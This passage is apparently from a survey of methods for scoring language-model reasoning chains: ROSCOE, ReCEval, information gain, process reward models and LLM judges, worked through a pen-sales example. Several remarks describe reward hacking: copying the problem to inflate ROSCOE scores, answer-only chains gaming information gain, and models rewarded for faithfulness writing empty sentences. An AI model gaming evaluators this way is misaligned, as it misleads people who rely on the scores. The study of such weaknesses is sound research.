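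ROSCOE's ability to judge equations therefore seems to come almost entirely from training on damaged equations. Golovneva and colleagues suggest that the embedding learned how equations relate to the problem. It may instead have learned what a damaged equation looks like, since shuffling the operations often produces a plainly false equation. A better test would use equations that are true but wrong for the problem. In the pen problem, the right equation is (12 × 8 − 15) × 2 = 162. The equation 12 × 8 × 2 − 15 = 177 is also true, but it subtracts the broken pens after multiplying by 2 instead of before.

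The individual scores are unreliable too. On ASDIV, intact equations had an average Info-Step of 0.705. A damaged solution containing "1/3=4" also scored 0.705, while a correct solution to a question about money left after two purchases, 10 − (3 + 2) = 5, scored 0.561.

None of the reference-free metrics detected missing steps consistently across the datasets. On EQASC, the repetition metrics had a D of −1, meaning that every chain with a missing step scored higher than every intact one. This is probably because many of these explanations have only two steps, so removing one leaves no other step to compare.

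ROSCOE's weakness at finding missing steps is serious because they were the most common error in a collection of 965 model-written chains. Five experts labelled the chains and found a missing step in 396 of them and a repetition in only 10. Repetition, the error ROSCOE was best at finding, was one of the rarest. The balance may differ for newer models, whose much longer chains leave more room for repetition.

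Seven metrics avoid this problem by using a worked solution. Several of them reached a D of 1.00 on all six datasets, as did ROUGE and BERTScore when given the worked solution. But the intact chain in these tests was the worked solution itself, so a metric could reach 1.00 just by detecting that two texts were not identical. The results therefore provide little evidence of how these metrics would rate a correct chain that uses a different method.

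In *RECEVAL*, Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) later tested ROSCOE on subtler errors, which they considered more realistic. They altered the intermediate conclusions of EntailmentBank chains, used ROSCOE's fine-tuned embedding, and again took the best metric in each family.

| Damage to EntailmentBank chains | Best ROSCOE result, original test | Best ROSCOE result, harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a step | 0.92 | 0.83 |
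| Insert a foreign statement | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Negate a step | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Swap steps | 0.67 | 0.22 |

The pattern fits the concern about training, though the two tests may differ in other ways. In the original test, the best result for negation came from Info-Chain. In the harder test, the similarity family reached only 0.40, and the 0.82 came from the contradiction checks, which do not use the fine-tuned embedding. ROSCOE's best result on the harder test's paraphrased steps was 0.64, so it detects repetition less well when the wording changes.

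### Uses in 2025 and 2026

ROSCOE is still a reasonable tool for finding steps that repeat earlier ones almost word for word, and for quickly searching for off-topic steps. For repetition, it is better to keep the similarity of every pair of steps than just the final score, because the pairs show where and how often repetition occurs. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026), a study of inefficient reasoning, also describes similarity metrics such as ROSCOE as most effective for overt repetition and less suited to fluent steps that contribute little. For arithmetic, a program that recalculates each equation would catch errors such as 96 − 15 = 71 every time.

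Chain length also limits ROSCOE. Golovneva and colleagues trained their embedding on texts of at most 512 tokens, and current models often write chains many times longer. Metrics that embed one step at a time can still handle such chains, but Info-Chain, the most sensitive metric in the tests on MATH, would require cutting or dividing the text.

Researchers still use ROSCOE, mostly for comparison with newer methods. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) used it to evaluate CRAFT, a method for post-processing reasoning chains. In all eight settings, CRAFT's chains scored higher than the models' original ones on Faithfulness, Grammar, Perplexity and a check for contradictions with the problem. This suggests that CRAFT's chains are written more clearly and stay closer to the problem, but none of the four scores measures whether the calculations are right.

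Other recent results are less encouraging. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) compared a base model with two further-trained versions on medical and general question sets. Other measures of knowledge and information gain separated the models, but average Faithfulness-Step was 0.781 for all three, and Info-Step differed by at most 0.001. Faithfulness-Step varied far more between question sets, from 0.74 to 0.84, than between models. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) found ROSCOE's scores noisy, dependent on a step-by-step format and highly sensitive to style, and used language models as judges instead.

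ROSCOE needs a separate cut-off for each dataset, and its scores are likely to agree less closely with expert judgements than the results on perturbed chains suggest. A system optimised for ROSCOE could also raise its alignment scores by copying the problem.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because researchers change the components. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (2026) included all four families as baselines but used one entailment model, deberta-xlarge-mnli, for every method. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* describes Grammar as the score of the least grammatical step, whereas Golovneva and colleagues defined it as an average. The original code is part of ParlAI, a repository that its owner archived in November 2023, so new users have to maintain their own copy.

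## Scoring a chain by inference and information gain: ReCEval

ReCEval (Prasad et al., 2023) treats a reasoning chain as an informal proof. It scores each step on correctness, which is whether the step follows from what is already known, and on informativeness, which is whether it brings the reader closer to the answer. It does this without a worked solution, although some of its scores come from models trained on human-written chains.

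### Premises and conclusions

A single step can contain several claims, which ReCEval calls reasoning content units. If the third step of the pen chain were the full sentence "There are 96 pens and 15 are broken, so 71 are left," it would contain two premises and a conclusion. A program finds the units by semantic role labelling, which picks out groups of subject, verb and object. It then uses word order to tell premises from conclusions. The last unit is usually the conclusion, but a unit that directly follows "because" or "since" is a premise. Bare equations such as 96 − 15 = 71 do not suit this method because they contain no verb.

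An entailment model then estimates the probability that a step's premises entail its conclusion. Prasad and colleagues apply this test strictly, so a conclusion that the premises neither entail nor contradict gets a low score. In one of their examples, a model's output states that the moon is a moon and the earth is a planet, so both are planets. The premises don't support the claim that the moon is a planet, so the step should fail.

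People often leave out obvious premises, and a strict test penalises them for it. ReCEval therefore has a looser version, which measures how much the premises help a language model produce the conclusion.

Another check compares the conclusion with every sentence of the problem and every earlier conclusion:

consistency of a step = 1 − highest probability of contradiction

This resembles ROSCOE's contradiction checks and, like them, can miss a conflict among three statements.

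For each metric, ReCEval scores a chain by its worst step. This shows the user which step to check, but a chain with one weak step can score the same as a chain with five.

### Usable information

To measure informativeness, ReCEval must define how much a step helps. Shannon's information theory measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another, but by that measure a deduction adds no information. The pen problem already determines that the answer is 162, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from 12 × 8 = 96, although a reader with limited ability would still find the step useful.

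*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) deals with this by measuring uncertainty for a chosen family of prediction models, V. If f[x](y) is the probability that model f gives to y after seeing x, the remaining uncertainty about Y is that of the best model in the family:

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log f[x](y) over all f in V

V-information is the amount by which X reduces that uncertainty:

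I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | no input) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this is the same as Shannon's measure. With a more limited family, the form of the input matters. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example that decrypting a text increases the information a model can use. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such a transformation only makes existing information more usable. A valid deduction also creates no new information, but makes the information already in its premises easier to use.

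V-information is an average over a dataset. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) introduced a version for single examples, pointwise V-information (PVI):

PVI(x → y) = log g[x](y) − log g′[no input](y)

Here g is a model trained to predict y from x, and g′ is one trained to predict y without it. The conditional form measures what x adds when the reader already has z:

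PVI(x → y | z) = log g[z, x](y) − log g′[z](y)

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and a gain of one bit means the probability of y has doubled. A negative value means the model predicts y better without x. The values depend on the model and its training data, so two evaluators can give the same step different scores.

ReCEval uses PVI twice. The looser correctness test is the PVI from a step's premises to its conclusion. The information gain of a step is its conditional PVI toward the chain's answer:

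information gain of step i = PVI(step i → predicted answer | earlier steps)

### Information gain on the pen chain

The probabilities below are invented. The chain's answer is 142 and the right answer is 162.

| Step | Probability of 142 | Gain toward 142, in bits | Probability of 162 | Gain toward 162, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any step | 0.05 | | 0.10 | |
| 1. 12 × 8 = 96 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
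| 2. Pens are usually plastic | 0.19 | −0.07 | 0.38 | −0.07 |
| 3. 96 − 15 = 71 | 0.60 | 1.66 | 0.08 | −2.25 |
| 4. 71 × 2 = 142 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.02 | −2.00 |
| 5. The income is 142 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.005 | −2.00 |

ReCEval has no answer key, so it measures the gain toward the chain's own answer, 142. The chain's score of −0.07 correctly identifies the remark about plastic. But the false subtraction has the second-highest gain, since a reader who believes that 71 pens are left is much closer to answering 142. The correctness checks alone must find that error.

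The gains toward 142 add up to log₂(0.99/0.05), or 4.3 bits, whatever steps the chain takes. A chain consisting only of "The income is 142" could gain all 4.3 bits in its one step, so its minimum would be far higher than that of any chain that included the intermediate steps. Information gain is therefore easy to game when it is the only check on the chain.

ReCEval's real scores are less clear-cut than these. Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a language model with 770 million parameters, on human-written chains and averaged its log-probabilities over all the tokens of the target text. For grade-school mathematics, that target is the question followed by the answer, so most of its tokens are the same regardless of the chain's conclusion. They also caution that gains can differ widely between problems, which makes it hard to set a single cut-off.

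### Tests on altered chains

Prasad and colleagues evaluated ReCEval on the same harder test of EntailmentBank chains that had lowered ROSCOE's results. They altered only derived conclusions because they had noticed a shortcut in ROSCOE's original test. The chains copy facts from the problem, so a metric can detect damage to a copied fact from the chain's lower similarity to the problem.

One example in the ReCEval paper is a chain concluding that the moon orbits the earth. The intact chain scored 0.86 on ROSCOE's similarity family and 0.91 on ReCEval's check within steps. Negating a copied fact lowered these scores to 0.24 and 0.21. Negating the derived conclusion instead lowered ReCEval's score to 0.25, but ROSCOE's only to 0.67.

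The table gives Somers' D on the harder test, with the best ROSCOE family for each error.

| Alteration | Best ROSCOE result | ReCEval | ReCEval score that achieved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.62 | 0.89 | PVI within the step |
| Negation | 0.82 | 0.88 | contradiction check |
| Swap | 0.22 | 0.39 | PVI within the step |
| Verbatim repetition | 0.83 | 0.66 | information gain |
| Paraphrased repetition | 0.64 | 0.68 | information gain |
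| Irrelevant true sentence | 0.54 | 0.67 | information gain |

ReCEval's advantage was much smaller on the original damaged chains: 0.89 against 0.85 for hallucination, 0.94 against 0.92 for negation, and 0.64 against 0.61 for swaps. Most of the improvement therefore depends on which alterations are considered realistic.

No single correctness score was best at detecting all three error types: hallucinations, negations and swaps. The PVI version reached 0.89 on hallucinations but only 0.14 on negations, probably because a negated conclusion uses almost the same words as the original and is nearly as easy to predict. The contradiction check reached 0.88 on negations but 0.45 on hallucinations. Strict entailment was the most even, with 0.71 on hallucinations, 0.86 on negations and 0.38 on swaps, so it is the safest single score when the likely errors are unknown.

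Information gain was steadier than ROSCOE when the padding was not a word-for-word copy. It can also avoid false alarms about repetitive wording. A correct solution about potted plants scored near 0 on ROSCOE's repetition metrics but 0.68 on information gain. A solution padded with a multiplication by 1 scored 0.46 on the repetition metrics but 0.12 on information gain.

Prasad and colleagues also tested whether every step in a good chain has a positive information gain. This was true of 72.7% of the human-written chains, compared with 35% to 39% of chains to which they had added a repetition, a paraphrase or an irrelevant sentence. Zero would still be a poor cut-off, because it would reject more than a quarter of the good chains and accept more than a third of the padded ones.

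Requiring progress only over every three consecutive steps raises the pass rate of good chains to 92.0%, but 81% to 83% of the padded chains then pass too.

### Units, step size and context

Splitting steps into units matters most for the entailment check, which needs separate premises and conclusions and depends heavily on how well the steps are split. When Prasad and colleagues replaced the automatic units with ones from EntailmentBank's own annotations, D rose from 0.71 to 0.89 for hallucinations and from 0.37 to 0.54 for swaps. Much of the remaining error on this test therefore comes from the splitting program.

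Sentences worked best as steps. For swaps, D was 0.38 with one sentence per step, 0.28 with one unit per step, and 0.13 with the whole chain as a single step, which leaves only the final conclusion to check.

The two kinds of check work best with different amounts of earlier text. The contradiction check detected negations better when it compared a conclusion with all earlier ones (0.90) than with only the latest (0.79). Information gain worked best with the two preceding steps, scoring 0.68 to 0.70 compared with 0.63 to 0.65 for the full chain. Prasad and colleagues used the two-step window for their final results. This window suits EntailmentBank's short chains but could be a weakness on the long chains of current models. If step 40 repeats step 3, step 3 falls outside the window, and the repetition may look like new information.

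The evaluator does not have to be fine-tuned. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL scored 0.05 to 0.09 lower than its fine-tuned version, but the larger LLaMA-7B scored 0.68 to 0.70, slightly better than either version of GPT-2 XL. Some commercial models do not give users the probabilities that PVI requires, so Prasad and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to state a likelihood between 0 and 1 instead. This method scored 0.54 to 0.58 on 50 chains, slightly better than GPT-2 XL on the same chains.

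### Errors that depend on several premises

Two later studies tested ReCEval on newer material, and it did poorly in both. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) scored individual steps instead of whole chains. It used PRMBench, DeltaBench (a benchmark of long chains) and ClaimTrees, a set of artificial proofs created for the study. To make ClaimTrees, the study removed a rule that a proof needs and labeled every later step that depends on that rule as unsound.

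The table gives macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores on sound and unsound steps, so a judge cannot do well by giving every step the same label. All methods used GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | PRMBench | DeltaBench | ClaimTrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCEval, check within the step | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| ReCEval, contradiction check | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Entailment from all earlier claims together | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
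| Prompted judge that reads the whole chain | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| ARES | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

You et al. attribute ReCEval's failures to errors that a judge can detect only by considering several premises together. ReCEval's check within a step can combine premises only if the step repeats them. In one ClaimTrees proof, this check accepted a step that used a nonexistent rule and the step that built on its result, while the contradiction check rejected a correct step.

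Their own method, ARES, admits a claim as a premise only if earlier claims support it. It starts from the statements in the problem and works through the chain in order. At each step, an entailment model estimates the probability that the claims admitted so far entail the new one, and ARES admits it with that probability. ARES repeats this process many times and averages the probabilities for each step. In the pen chain, it should rarely admit "71 are left", so the claim that sales come to 142 would usually have no support. ARES thus marks a step that relies on an earlier error as unsound, even if the step's own calculation is valid.

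ARES needs many model calls. A ten-step chain requires 265 samples per step to keep the sampling error within 0.1, according to the formula in You et al. Reusing earlier results cut the calls to 3–31% of the theoretical requirement. The guarantee covers only sampling error, so a poor entailment model still gives poor scores. ARES scored only 0.50 on DeltaBench with the smaller Qwen3-4B as its entailment model.

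The other study, *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, used chains in which five recent models had assessed political claims. It applied up to six of fourteen kinds of alteration to each chain and measured how well each metric tracked the number of alterations. ReCEval's D ranged from about 0 to 0.05 across the models, below ROSCOE's embedding-based families at 0.10 to 0.13. MarODE, the rival metric that the study proposes, reached 0.24 to 0.29. The study reports one overall ReCEval score, which could hide a component that works, whereas Prasad and colleagues chose the best score for each error type. Even so, the result gives little reason to trust ReCEval on new material without testing it there first.

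For a new project, individual ReCEval metrics are probably more useful than the full set. Information gain can identify padding, especially with a larger evaluator. For validity, checking a step against several premises together is better than the original pairwise comparison.

### Other measures of information gain

ReCEval's information gain comes from REV, a metric for whole explanations. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, wanted to penalise explanations that merely restate the question and its answer. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, the sentence "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" contains the answer but no reason for it. REV uses such a sentence, b, as a baseline and measures what the explanation r adds to it:

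REV = log g[r, b](answer) − log g′[b](answer)

This baseline directly addresses chains that consist only of their answer, which ReCEval would reward. On a set of commonsense questions, two earlier metrics gave high scores to empty restatements, while REV gave them low scores. Like ReCEval, REV can still give a positive score to an explanation of a wrong answer, because both measure support for whatever answer the model chose.

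In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024) instead measured how much information each step adds about the correct answer. They trained a supervisor model to predict that answer from the chain so far. In the pen example, the false subtraction would score −2.25 bits, but the valid steps that carry its error forward would also score about −2 bits each.

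Their tests included the human-labelled steps of PRM800K. The average gain was 0.168 for correct steps, 0.058 for wrong ones and −0.011 for steps the annotators had marked neutral. Wrong steps thus helped the supervisor slightly more than neutral ones, so the measure does not cleanly separate correct steps from wrong ones. With the best threshold, it caught 84% of the wrong steps but also flagged 37% of the correct ones.

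An arithmetic test shows where this measure can improve on sampling continuations. Ton and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to calculate 3x, then 2y, then their sum. The model mostly failed at the addition, typically when one number was large and the other small. The numbers in the problem already determined whether the addition would fail, so only 5% to 7% of continuations from the first two steps reached the right answer, and scoring by continuations would have marked those correct steps as wrong. The information gains for the three steps were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027, with the lowest correctly identifying the addition as the failing step. But the method requires correct answers and a separately trained supervisor, which they acknowledge is expensive.

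Later papers define information gain differently. *Think or Not?* (2025) takes the model's probabilities for a list of candidate answers and calculates how much each step reduces their entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly. Entropy also falls when the model becomes certain of a wrong answer, so a second score measures movement toward the correct one. *PRInTS* (2025) applies information gain to models that search for information over many steps. It measures how much each step changes the accuracy of sampled continuations, then trains a process reward model to predict that change.

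*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) credits a step only if it raises confidence in the correct answer above the highest level reached so far. If confidence falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and then returns to 0.4, an ordinary information-gain score would credit the recovery with 2 bits, but this rule gives it nothing. A model therefore cannot earn credit by undoing its own progress and restoring it.

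*ETR* (2026) does not need an answer. It measures how much each step reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token. This measure takes little compute but is only loosely related to whether the step is right.

| Measure | What it scores | What counts as a gain | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| REV | whole explanation | support for the given answer beyond a restatement | two trained evaluators |
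| ReCEval | each step | higher probability of the chain's own answer | a trained or large evaluator |
| Ton and colleagues | each step | higher probability of the correct answer | correct answers, a trained supervisor |
| *Think or Not?* | each step | less uncertainty among candidate answers | a list of candidates |
| *PRInTS* | each step | higher accuracy of continuations | correct answers, many samples |
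| *Stepwise Penalization* | each step | new highest confidence in the correct answer | correct answers |
| *ETR* | each step | less uncertainty about the next token | the model's probabilities |

Several of these measures serve as training rewards, and rewarding informativeness can correct a weakness of rewarding truth alone. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), small models received a reward for every sentence that was faithful to a source text. They began to write correct sentences that added nothing, so the researchers penalized low information gain.

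### Implicit knowledge, arithmetic and faithfulness

ReCEval assumes that the problem and the chain contain all the knowledge needed to judge a step. If a step relies on an unstated fact, its score depends on whether the evaluator model has learned that fact. Prasad and colleagues advise against relying on their metrics when an inference needs a lot of outside knowledge. Their advice excludes much expert writing, such as in medicine, because authors leave out what other experts already know.

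The ReCEval paper recommends a calculator for arithmetic, which its metrics were not designed for. On model-written solutions to grade-school problems, ReCEval's best correlation with human ratings of overall quality was 0.36.

Lee and Hockenmaier note that researchers use "faithfulness" both for consistency with the problem and earlier steps and for an accurate account of the model's internal reasoning. Like other metrics for written steps, ReCEval addresses only the first meaning. Its information gain measures how much a step helps T5-large predict the answer, which may differ from how much the step helped the model that wrote the chain.

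## Scoring steps with trained reward models and prompted language models

Language models have largely replaced ROSCOE and ReCEval because they can catch many of the errors that these older metrics miss. Some of these models are trained process reward models (PRMs), and others are general models prompted to check the steps.

### How a process reward model learns

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, built a PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. They put a marker after every step and trained the model to predict a positive or negative label there. Training reduces the cross-entropy between each step's score rₜ, which lies between 0 and 1, and its label yₜ:

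loss for step t = −[yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ)]

If a step's label is 0.75, the loss is lowest when the score is also 0.75. A PRM therefore learns to predict whatever its labels measure.

### Where the labels come from

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023. People marked about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. The labels cover only one subject and the writing style of one family of models. This matters because a PRM's performance can fall when the subject, difficulty or format of the chains changes, according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025).

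Math-Shepherd, a PRM from December 2023, learned instead from estimates of each step's value, based on whether sampled continuations from that step reached the right answer. If 6 of 8 continuations succeed, soft estimation gives the step a score of 6/8 = 0.75. Hard estimation gives it a 1 because at least one continuation succeeded, and gives a 0 only if all eight fail.

Eight continuations per step leave a lot of uncertainty, since a result of 6 out of 8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.41 to 0.93. A chain of 20 steps also needs 160 continuations at that rate. OmegaPRM, another method in the survey, saves computation by finding the first error with binary search. It tests a point in the middle of the chain, then searches the later half if a continuation succeeds and the earlier half if none does. About five tests are enough for 20 steps, but the search can miss the first error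 if a continuation recovers from it.

The third source is a stronger language model that checks each step. This needs no annotators and can work without an answer key, but the PRM may learn the stronger model's mistakes. Some researchers combine sources, as in the classifier described earlier, which counted a step as good only when a critic model and sampled continuations agreed. Requiring agreement removes many errors that only one source makes, but not errors that both make. BiRM and DuaShepherd instead have separate outputs for the step's correctness and the chance of reaching the right answer.

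### Why a flawed step can get a high label

The 0.75 in the example estimates one particular model's chance of success, not whether the step is valid. The false step 96 − 15 = 71 in the pen chain had a value of 0.2, but it would get 0.75 if a stronger model corrected the mistake in 6 of 8 continuations.

Hard estimation makes this worse. If a model repairs the mistake 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so the false step will usually be labelled correct. With 32 continuations, the chance is over 99%. The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If a model succeeds only 5% of the time after a correct step, all eight continuations fail 66% of the time, and the step is labelled incorrect.

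Xie and colleagues measured the effect by comparing hard-estimated labels with the human labels in PRM800K. They sampled continuations from seven Qwen2.5 models. The labels matched the human ones on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, and larger models did no better. Labels from a general model with 32 billion parameters matched on 63.1% of steps, compared with 65.5% for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

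A PRM trained on such labels can repeat their errors. In one example, the problem was to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101, and one step wrongly treated 481 (13 × 37) as prime. The PRM scored this step 88.9 out of 100 and the next step, which used the false claim, 86.7. In another chain, it gave only 40.3 to a step that reached the correct value for a number written in base 3.

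To reduce the false positives, Xie and colleagues had a language model check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step being scored. They counted those that did as failures. If four of the six successes in the example had corrected the step, the soft label would fall from 0.75 to 0.25. The hard label, which Xie and colleagues used, would still be 1 because two successes would remain.

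This filter raised agreement with the human labels to between 66.7% and 71.0%, so about three steps in ten were still labelled wrongly. To reduce the remaining noise, a second procedure trains a PRM, replaces any label that differs from the PRM's score by more than a set threshold, and trains again. This assumes that a large disagreement usually means the label is wrong. With labels this noisy, the procedure could also train the PRM on its own mistakes. However, average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with raw labels to 44.3 with the filter and 57.4 with both, which suggests that the procedure helps overall.

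### Separate scores for validity and redundancy

A single score can't show whether a step is wrong or merely useless. ReasonEval, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to separate the two. They trained a classifier on PRM800K to estimate the probabilities that a step is positive, neutral or negative, then calculated two scores:

validity = p(positive) + p(neutral)

redundancy = p(neutral)

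Suppose the classifier gives the remark that pens are usually plastic probabilities of 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05. The remark's validity is then 0.95 and its redundancy is 0.80. The false subtraction might get 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85, for a validity of 0.15 and a redundancy of 0.05. A chain's scores are the lowest validity and the highest redundancy among its steps.

Xia and colleagues found that models with more accurate answers did not necessarily write better steps. A high redundancy score doesn't always mean repetition or padding, because PRM800K's annotators also used the neutral label for ambiguous or misleading steps.

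### Judges that explain their scores

ReasonEval and most other PRMs return only numbers. Liu and colleagues call these discriminative, in contrast to generative reward models, which write an assessment before giving a verdict. Some generative models are specially trained for this. ThinkPRM learned from checks written by another model, and GenPRM can run code to test a calculation. A critic model needs only a prompt, often with a rubric listing what to look for. If the rubric omits an important requirement, the score can be misleading even when the written comments sound convincing.

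Different criteria in a rubric can measure nearly the same thing. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, asked GPT-4o-mini to rate chains from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality, following Lee and Hockenmaier's categories. Across 54 combinations of a model and a question set, the first three criteria had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with each other, while factuality had correlations of 0.35 to 0.61 with them. The rubric's wording may contribute to this, because it deducts marks for shortcuts and unjustified answers under faithfulness and for missing logical links under coherence, so a chain can lose marks twice for the same gap.

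The judge also received the correct answer, which makes faulty chains easier to spot but limits the method to problems with an answer key. To check the judge, ten people each rated 50 chains. Its ratings were within one point of theirs 78% of the time, a lenient test on a five-point scale, and the rank correlation was 0.73. Only one person rated each chain, so the study couldn't measure how well people agreed with one another.

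### Scoring only a model's most confident chains

Pathak and colleagues wanted to know whether a model reasons well when it is most confident, because many systems choose among sampled answers by confidence. Their Filtered Reasoning Score (FRS) describes a model's performance on a question set rather than the quality of a single chain. They calculate it as follows:

1. The model writes 16 chains for each problem.
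2. A program computes each chain's confidence, which is the average probability of the least likely 10% of its tokens.
3. The program pools the chains from all problems and keeps the most confident 10%.
4. GPT-4o-mini rates a random sample of 50 of these.
5. The program rescales the ratings and averages them to give a score from 0 to 100.

They tested nine open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters on six question sets. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, two models both had 63.6% accuracy but differed by 16.5 points on FRS. The overall rankings also changed, as these four models show. The first column uses one answer per problem, and the numbers in brackets are ranks among the nine models.

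| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy of the most confident chains | FRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5 (1) | 64.5 (6) | 68.1 (7) |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 68.9 (2) | 79.3 (1) | 69.7 (6) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 68.2 (3) | 77.1 (2) | 88.5 (1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.9 (8) | 70.2 (3) | 79.9 (2) |

Pathak and colleagues emphasise Qwen2.5-7B's fall from first to seventh and the small DeepSeek model's rise from eighth to second. Most of each change already appears in the middle column, which doesn't include the judge's ratings, so both changes reflect confidence more than the quality of the steps.

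The judge makes a larger difference for Phi-4-Reasoning. Its most confident chains had the highest accuracy, but many consisted of a short correct solution followed by repetitive text. Repetition is easy to predict, so it raised the model's measured confidence, while the judge gave these chains lower scores. FRS is useful for finding such failures, but anyone who reports it should also give the accuracy of the same chains.

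Pathak and colleagues also scored chains with a PRM. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.15 with the rubric scores across all chains, but 0.78 among the most confident ones. The choice of scorer can therefore change the results considerably.

### Scoring the form of an argument

In *TRACE*, Kim and Yang (2026) score how a chain is argued without checking whether it is right. They start from philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of arguments, in which evidence supports a claim, a warrant connects the two, and backing supports the warrant. A qualifier expresses how certain the claim is, and a rebuttal raises an exception. They add two labels from psychologist John Flavell's work on how people think about their own thinking. Monitoring is for sentences that check progress, and evaluation is for sentences that judge the reasoning.

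A small classifier gives each sentence any of these eight labels that apply. TRACE then combines two scores:

- State validity compares each sentence's labels with a list of ten approved labels and combinations, such as a claim alone or evidence with a warrant. An exact match scores 1, and a partial match scores the number of shared labels divided by the number of different labels in the two sets. The result is the average over all sentences.
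- Transition coherence looks at each pair of neighbouring sentences. Moving from a warrant to a claim is good, while moving from one monitoring sentence to another is bad. The score is ½ × ((good − bad) / all transitions + 1).

TRACE = 0.7 × state validity + 0.3 × transition coherence

Suppose the correct answer is 81 pens, but a model writes, "Subtracting the broken pens gives the number left to sell. So 71 pens are left." If the classifier labels these sentences as a warrant and a claim, state validity and coherence are both 1, and so is TRACE. Another model writes the same warrant, then "Wait, let me check that", "I'm counting again" and "81 pens are left." The two monitoring sentences match nothing on the approved list, so state validity is 0.5. One good transition and one bad one cancel out, so coherence is also 0.5. The correct chain therefore scores 0.5, half as much as the wrong one.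 Kim and Yang acknowledge that TRACE can fail in both ways.

Kim and Yang's main result comes from 26,320 chains that seven models generated for 39 question sets. Across the 273 combinations of model and question set, average TRACE had a correlation of 0.741 with answer accuracy. This figure is probably too high, because they tried every permutation of good and bad transitions and kept the one that correlated best with accuracy on these benchmarks. They report no test on new data.

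Question difficulty may explain much of the correlation, because harder sets could lower accuracy and make models hesitate more. TRACE is less reliable for comparing models on the same set. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, DeepSeek-R1 answered 90% of the questions correctly with an average TRACE of 0.556, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 27% correctly with 0.573. Correct chains scored higher than incorrect ones in all six subject areas, but only by 0.038 to 0.071.

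In a separate test comparing two models' answers, TRACE picked the same winner as GPT-4.1 in 64% of comparisons for mathematics, 56% for coding, and 50% for creative writing, where it did no better than guessing. TRACE seems best suited to describing how models argue, such as how often they hedge or recheck. Kim and Yang also used it as part of a training reward.

### Comparing two chains

A judge may find it easier to decide which of two chains is better than to give each an absolute score. Zhang and colleagues use such comparisons to train a reward model for long chains. They take their graphs of how steps depend on each other and merge each unbranched run of steps into one unit. A language model then compares the overall structure of two chains by reading a short summary of every unit, with notes on where each chain branches and merges. It compares the quality of the steps by reading the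 full text of the path that leads to each chain's final answer.

The judge compares efficiency and effectiveness in each form, then combines the four verdicts into an overall preference. Because judges can favour whichever chain comes first, Zhang and colleagues run each comparison in both orders and keep only pairs with a consistent winner. Reading only the main path reduces the amount of text to judge and ignores mistakes in abandoned attempts, which seldom affect the answer, but it is less suitable for a user who wants to find every false step.

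They used DeepSeek-V3.2 to compare chains in this way and trained their Thinking Reward Model on 103,000 of the resulting pairs. It gives each chain a score s, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that the first chain is better:

P(a is better than b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sₐ − s_b))

A one-point lead corresponds to a probability of 73%. Every chain in the training pairs had a correct final answer, so the model had to learn differences in reasoning rather than detect wrong answers.

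On about 1,500 held-out pairs, it chose the preferred chain 88.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a PRM for judging mathematical steps, did so only 46.3% of the time, though it was not designed to choose between two correct solutions. The same automatic procedure had labelled the held-out pairs, so the 88.6% measures how well the model reproduces DeepSeek-V3.2's preferences, and people might prefer different chains. Best-of-N selection provides some evidence that the model is useful, as using it to choose among 16 chains raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 44.7% to 64.0%.

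### Cost, explanation and the judge's own ability

A discriminative PRM can score a step without generating a critique, which makes it practical for ranking many chains, but its training labels can be expensive. TRACE's classifier has 184 million parameters and takes about two seconds per chain on a GPU, compared with four for a judge with 7 billion parameters. On a CPU, the classifier takes about ten seconds. Prompted judges can be inexpensive. Pathak and colleagues paid about $12 for GPT-4o-mini to rate 13,500 chains. Judging costs more with longer chains, stronger judges and a separate call for every step.

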